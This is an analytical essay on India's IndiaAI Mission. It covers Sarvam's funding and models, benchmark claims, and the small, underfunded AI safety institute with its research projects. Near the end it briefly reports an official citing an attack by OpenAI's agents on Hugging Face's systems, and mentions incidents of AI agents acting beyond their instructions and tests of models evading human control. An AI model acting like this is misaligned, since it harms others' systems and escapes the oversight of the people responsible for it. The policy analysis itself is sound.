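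Investors did examine Sarvam's business, and many were unimpressed. Some refused at the outset, and the venture firm Accel dropped out late in the talks because of Sarvam's late start and business model, according to ThePrint. Nvidia invested but declined to lead the round. By June, TelecomLive's *AI mission startups face funding gap* put the amount raised at $234 million, with a valuation of $1.5 billion.

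Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed, one of Sarvam's existing investors, gave Business Today a good reason for the caution. He estimated that Indian companies together spend perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, and a few hundred million at most. Sarvam could have excellent technology and still struggle to find enough paying customers. Das had made a similar point about demand in 2025, and he did not really withdraw it when he praised the speech models.

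### Unsigned agreements

Sarvam had its GPUs and investors, but in May 2026 the press reported complaints from founders elsewhere in the programme. At least five of the twelve funding agreements were still unsigned, and about Rs 159 crore for salaries and data had not arrived. Founders were unsure who would own the intellectual property. They also disliked the funding terms, under which 40 per cent of the support was a grant and the government could recover the other 60 per cent.

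These terms probably explain why Sarvam's subsidy was only 40 per cent of its computing bill. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* had reported that foundation-model teams would get all their computing free. The mission seems to cover the full bill at first, with only Rs 98.68 crore of it as a gift.

The remaining Rs 148 crore probably pays for the government's planned shareholding. Kumar described the arrangement in mid-2025 as computing in exchange for equity, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. Free Press Journal put the stake at 1–2 per cent. Rs 148 crore was about $15.5 million at the June 2026 exchange rate, or 1 per cent of a company worth $1.5 billion, which is consistent with that stake.

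This is a cheap way for Sarvam to pay for computing. A small startup with a low valuation would have to give up a much larger stake for the same support. Most of the others had raised only a fraction of what Sarvam had, and they were also the least able to pay staff while they waited. The Rs 159 crore is only about 7 per cent of the total support, but a team needs engineers and data to do much with free GPUs.

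Singh had told applicants that builders would keep their intellectual property. He also said that government-sponsored models would be publicly available. A company can own a model and still let everyone use it, as Sarvam did with the two models it released openly in March 2026. But the right to sell a model is worth less once anybody can download it, so founders had reason to want the details in a contract.

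The complaints appeared after Singh had left, when the mission had no announced chief executive, which may have made the delays worse. But the mission had selected all the teams under Singh, including the last eight six months before his transfer. The delays in signing agreements, which limited how much startups benefited from being selected, therefore began under him.

### Singh's replies

Singh does not appear to have answered Das directly. He defended the mission more generally, saying that it funded models for the problems they would solve and that India needed models trained on its own languages and circumstances.

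He illustrated the language problem to Swissnex by comparing the sizes of Wikipedia's language editions. English Wikipedia has more than 7 million articles, Hindi has at most 200,000, and several other Indian languages have only a few thousand. Models learn from text like this, so they tend to be weaker in languages that have less of it.

That is a strong argument for collecting Indian data but a weaker one for training from scratch, because a company can also add Indian data to an existing foreign model, as Sarvam did with Mistral Small. Singh's other argument was independence. He told Bloomberg that AI was "as strategic as atomic energy or space technology", and recalled how Microsoft had cut off Nayara Energy, a Russian-backed Indian refiner, from its own data on Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft could do this because it ran the servers, whereas Mistral cannot switch off an open model that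 an Indian company has already downloaded. Probably the best reason to pay for training from scratch is that it teaches Indian engineers how to build the next model themselves if foreign companies stop releasing theirs.

Singh also told Swissnex that models such as Sarvam's were "performing better than OpenAI and Gemini on certain multilingual benchmarks". He did not specify which models or benchmarks. The comparisons made around the time of the summit were as follows.

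| Sarvam model | Compared with | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Vision | Gemini, ChatGPT | Reading documents |
| Bulbul V3 | Gemini, ChatGPT | Turning text into speech |
| Sarvam-30B | Gemma 27B, Qwen-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and other small open models | Mathematics and code |
| Sarvam-105B | GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.5-Air | General knowledge, mathematics and code |

ICAI's *India’s Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders* supports the claim for documents and speech, reporting that Sarvam beat Gemini and ChatGPT on tests that matter for Indian languages. Das praised the same document and speech products.

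The evidence for the language models is weaker. Outlook Business lists the models that Sarvam compared with its 30-billion-parameter model, all of similar size. Sarvam-105B scored 90.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and 98.6 per cent on the mathematics test Math500, according to Sachdeva. That put it level with or ahead of GPT-OSS-120B on several measures. GPT-OSS-120B is a free model that OpenAI released for others to run, and it was much weaker than the company's best. MMLU and Math500 are also old tests on which many good models score near the top, and neither tests Indian languages.

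Sachdeva does cite one result for Indian languages, a preference of about 90 per cent for Sarvam's models over competing ones. That is impressive, but the figure comes from Sarvam and does not show that its models beat the leading versions of Gemini or ChatGPT. Singh's claim depended heavily on the word "certain". He was right about specialised tools but had not shown that an Indian language model was better than the best American ones.

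### What the chosen teams had released by late 2026

By the end of November 2026, nine of the twelve teams had released or announced a model, if Chariot is counted in place of Gan AI. The table compares these models with the plans, where the teams or the government had given a planned size.

| Team | Planned | Released or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | 120 billion parameters | Language models of 30 and 105 billion (February) |
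| Gnani AI | 14-billion voice model | Vachana speech models (February) |
| BharatGen | One trillion | Param2, 17 billion (February) |
| Fractal Analytics | – | Vaidya 2.0, for health care (February) |
| Tech Mahindra | – | Hindi model for schools (February) |
| Avataar | – | Varya, a 14-billion video model (June) |
| Soket AI | 120 billion | EKA-1, in 22 Indian languages and English (November) |
| ZenteiQ | – | Dhīr, 2 and 5 billion (November) |
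| Gan AI, apparently now Chariot | 70-billion speech model | Chariot-1, an 11-billion language model and a speech model (November) |

The government gave a lower count in July, when it told Parliament that it was supporting 20 model proposals and that five models were public, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*.

Varya is a good example of the practical models Singh said he wanted. IANS's *India AI Mission launches video story generating AI model* (2026) reports that it produces a video in 4 steps instead of 50, at Rs 0.48 per second of footage. Avataar achieved this through distillation, training a model to imitate the output of a slower or larger one. As with Sarvam-M, this raises the question of how much of the work began elsewhere, but cheap video is useful to a small business regardless. At the launch, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant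 at MeitY, called Varya an answer to people who said India could not build such models.

The Dhīr models also address a clear need, since they can run on a phone without an internet connection. Soket's plans changed more. In 2025 the government said Soket's model would serve defence, health care and education. By November 2026, Soket's chief executive was describing a model for banking, financial services and cybersecurity in IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026).

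IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) calls Chariot one of the first four teams selected for the programme. But Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*, says that its founders started the company in 2026, a year after the mission picked those four. Three of the four, Sarvam, Soket and Gnani, have released models under their own names, so Chariot has presumably taken the place of the fourth, Gan AI. Chariot's language model is less than a sixth of the size that Gan AI had planned for its speech model, though Chariot has done original work on Indian scripts. It maps similar letters in 12 scripts to a shared alphabet, which uses up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokeniser.

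There is much less evidence that people use these models. Sachdeva found little public data on use in early 2026, when most of the models were new or unfinished. Sarvam has since made the most progress in finding customers. In October 2026 it signed a five-year agreement with the Ministry of Defence to develop AI for the army, navy and air force, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). The armed forces have reason to want a model that India controls, and they are a much easier market for Sarvam than the companies and consumers who can already use ChatGPT.

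## The small safety institute

In January 2025, the government called for proposals for Indian models and announced an AI safety institute. The mission's main models appeared about a year later, but by October 2026 the institute still did not formally exist.

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test AI models for risks and develop better ways to measure those risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Singapore and others followed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, noted that India had signed two international statements endorsing the idea and recommended that it set up its own institute.

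### Announced but not yet constituted

By December 2024, MeitY had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about how the institute should work, according to a ministry reply in Parliament's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024). Vaishnaw announced the institute in January 2025, with Singh present. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central office coordinates projects at universities, research bodies and companies. The mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar pays for the projects. IndiaAI wanted the research to use Indian datasets and suit India's languages and cultures.

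Official accounts conflict on whether the institute has been set up. In December 2025 the press reported Singh as saying that the mission was still setting it up. Three months later New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as at work. A government release from late July 2026 also treated it as established, according to SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary for civil service exam candidates. But on 29 July Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the lower house that the institute was still "being established", according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). In October Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said that more projects would follow once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part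 of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

Prasada and Shrivastava are the more reliable sources, since one was answering Parliament in writing and the other helps run the mission. The accounts also agree if "established" refers to the research projects, which were running, rather than to the organisation meant to coordinate them. Neither man is reported to have named a director or given a staff count or a separate budget. An institute that the government has not constituted probably has few or no staff of its own, so the mission's officials presumably manage the grants.

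### Rs 20 crore over five years

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar has Rs 20.46 crore, or about $2.5 million, for the mission's five years. This is 0.2 per cent of the mission's outlay and a fifth of what it set aside for overheads and contingencies. BharatGen's computing award is 48 times as large.

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. That budget is roughly 170 times the annual average of the Indian pillar's five-year allocation. Researchers cost much less to employ in India, but the difference is far less than a hundredfold.

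Singapore is a closer comparison because it also built its institute around a university. In 2024 it gave the role to Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, which the government had set up two years earlier with S$50 million (about $37 million). Singapore, with six million people, had committed about fifteen times as much as India.

The Cabinet set the Indian figure in March 2024, ten months before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so nobody had calculated it for an institute. More seriously, the government then gave the pillar a much bigger job with no apparent increase in funding. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), presented to Parliament the day before Singh's transfer order, still gives Rs 20.46 crore. This is weak evidence on its own, because the committee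 reproduced a MeitY submission that seems to date from early 2025. But neither Prasada nor Shrivastava is reported to have mentioned an increase later that year. SuperKalam's headline figure of Rs 10,371 crore for the safety pillar is a mistake, since that is the budget of the entire mission.

The mission could hardly plead poverty, with almost all of its outlay unspent at the end of 2025.

### What the money buys

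MeitY listed the first eight safety projects in December 2024, and the mission had approved 13 by July 2026. If the 13 projects split the whole allocation equally, with nothing spent on the central office, each would get about Rs 1.6 crore ($190,000), less than the smallest known award to a foundation-model team.

| Subject | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| Machine unlearning in generative models | IIT Jodhpur |
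| Synthetic data to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee |
| Reducing bias in health care systems | NIT Raipur |
| Explainable and private AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC |
| Tools for assessing fairness | IIIT Delhi, TEC |
| ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing algorithms | Civic Data Labs |
| Track-LLM, for testing the governance of language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC |

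The project at IIT Jodhpur aims to remove specific information, such as a person's private details, from a trained model. This is difficult because training spreads the influence of every document across billions of parameters, and retraining without the offending document costs far too much. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing parameters, and must do so without damaging the other information in the model. Researchers elsewhere have tried the same approach to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so this work could matter well beyond privacy.

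ParakhAI is an open-source toolkit for "participatory" audits, in which people outside the development team help check an algorithm. Someone who was refused a welfare payment may notice a pattern that an engineer would miss. The privacy project led from Delhi uses federated learning. With this method, several hospitals, for example, could train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates while each keeps its own patient records.

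The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a government standards body, has a part in three of the eight projects, which gives the tools from those three projects some chance of becoming official tests.

The mission's second call, launched around the time of the announcement, shifted towards deepfakes, which are faked recordings or images of real people. IndiaAI asked for detection tools, watermarks, labels, risk assessment and stress tests. The later projects include Saakshya, which detects deepfakes, and AI Vishleshak, which looks for forged audio and video. These tools address a real problem in a country with more than 900 million internet users, but detectors need constant updating as the fakes improve.

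### What the institute does not do

The British institute is best known for testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their release. Its staff examine whether a model can help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, find and exploit flaws in software, or evade human control. They need developers to give them access to the models, and they also need experts in weapons and hacking and a lot of computing power.

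None of India's first eight projects is designed for this kind of work. Track-LLM and the stress-testing tools in the second call come closest, but they only help if someone has access to the models and permission to test them. The hub-and-spoke design makes that access harder to get. It draws on good university researchers at low cost and suits subjects like unlearning, but OpenAI or Anthropic is unlikely to give an unreleased model to a series of professors on small grants. A permanent central team could negotiate access and keep the results confidential, but India has not built one.

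### Advice before the launch, complaints after it

Most of the detailed writing about the institute is advice from 2024. The Carnegie Endowment argued that safety expertise and testing capacity could help India avoid burdensome regulation and help companies work across borders, so it expected industry support. Rudra Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, an essay for Carnegie's Indian branch, offered "loose thoughts" on a distinctly Indian version. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* expressed hope that India would open the first such body in the Global South and speak for emerging economies, but stressed that it should also concentrate on domestic needs.

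Singh's office largely followed this last piece of advice. But the advisers did not recommend an institute without a testing staff, so they cannot be cited as supporting the result.

There is little criticism of what the government actually built, perhaps because it built so little. The sharpest is a Hindustan Times opinion article of 1 October 2026, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. Its headline implies that the announcement twenty months earlier had produced nothing, which was fair because the article defined a safety institute by its work on testing models. The article warned that if India waited, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world".

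A week later Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which hosts the unlearning project, complained that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. Vatsa's claim is too strong if taken literally, since Indian academics had already published tests of social bias in language models. But his complaint is damaging because an institute with this mandate should produce benchmarks for Indian conditions, and doing so does not require access to anyone's secret models.

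Others criticised Indian safety policy without discussing the institute. A December 2025 opinion piece in The Pioneer, *India risks becoming an AI rule-taker unless it builds standards fast*, objected that India had "no unified national safety standards or audit framework yet". ParakhAI and the fairness tools could supply parts of such a framework, but a national standard also needs an official body to adopt it. In October 2026, the experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* wanted rules written for India on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks.

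### Singh's case for "impact"

Singh argued that governance should encourage responsible use of AI instead of restricting its development, and he regarded bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy as the pressing risks for India. He also wanted the international AI summits to shift their focus from "safety" to "impact". He does not seem to have defended the size of the safety budget.

There are good reasons for this approach. India does not build the most powerful models, so limits on Indian developers would hold back companies like Sarvam without making frontier models safer. Bias and deepfakes are also hurting people now. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said at the network's launch meeting that organisations in the Global South could spot dangers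 in everyday use that laboratory tests miss.

The New Delhi summit addressed safety despite Singh's preference for "impact". The series had already dropped "safety" from its title in Paris in 2025, but the New Delhi program included several sessions on international safety coordination. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, the official account of one session, acknowledged that the most advanced AI was developing faster than the institutions meant to govern it.

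A focus on local harms is a reason to design the institute differently, but not to keep it small. At the research network's launch, Singh said that everyone agreed on the need for safe AI, and that the hard part was developing the technical tools and benchmarks, especially for use in many languages. Checking a model for bias in 22 official languages takes more work than checking it in English, because each language needs its own test questions and native speakers to judge the answers. Foreign tests also seldom cover discrimination based on caste or region.

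The government also plans to use AI very widely. Prasada told Parliament that the mission had identified 762 possible uses across 62 ministries, compared with 13 safety projects. Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council, gave the example of a small farmer who relies on an AI forecast. A confidently wrong forecast could ruin the farmer, even if the system is accurate on average. She warned that unless India made safety part of the design, its technology might never bring the improvements to people's lives promised in its policies. Her concern is impact, which is also Singh's standard, and addressing it would take a good deal of testing.

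Local and frontier risks are also harder to separate than his argument requires. Indians use foreign models, and criminals can use them against Indians. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil, and a foreign institute may never test for that. India could sensibly leave most testing of models for weapons risks to Britain and the United States, but it would still need specialists to interpret the results and repeat the important tests in Indian languages.

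After Singh left, officials continued to make a version of his argument. In September 2026, IT ministry sources quoted in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* rejected calls for a pause because "we are not at the frontier end of it". That is a good reason for India to continue its own research, but being behind the frontier does not protect India from other countries' models. The same sources said the ministry was tightening the rules for reporting incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions.

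Shrivastava went further in October, arguing that proper regulation was badly needed. He cited as evidence Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both involve the kind of frontier system that India's safety projects were not set up to test.

The next day Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, covering safety, deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The paper was still not out on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. If advances in foreign models can delay India's rules, the ministry needs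 people who can examine those models, whatever it thinks of the risks at home.
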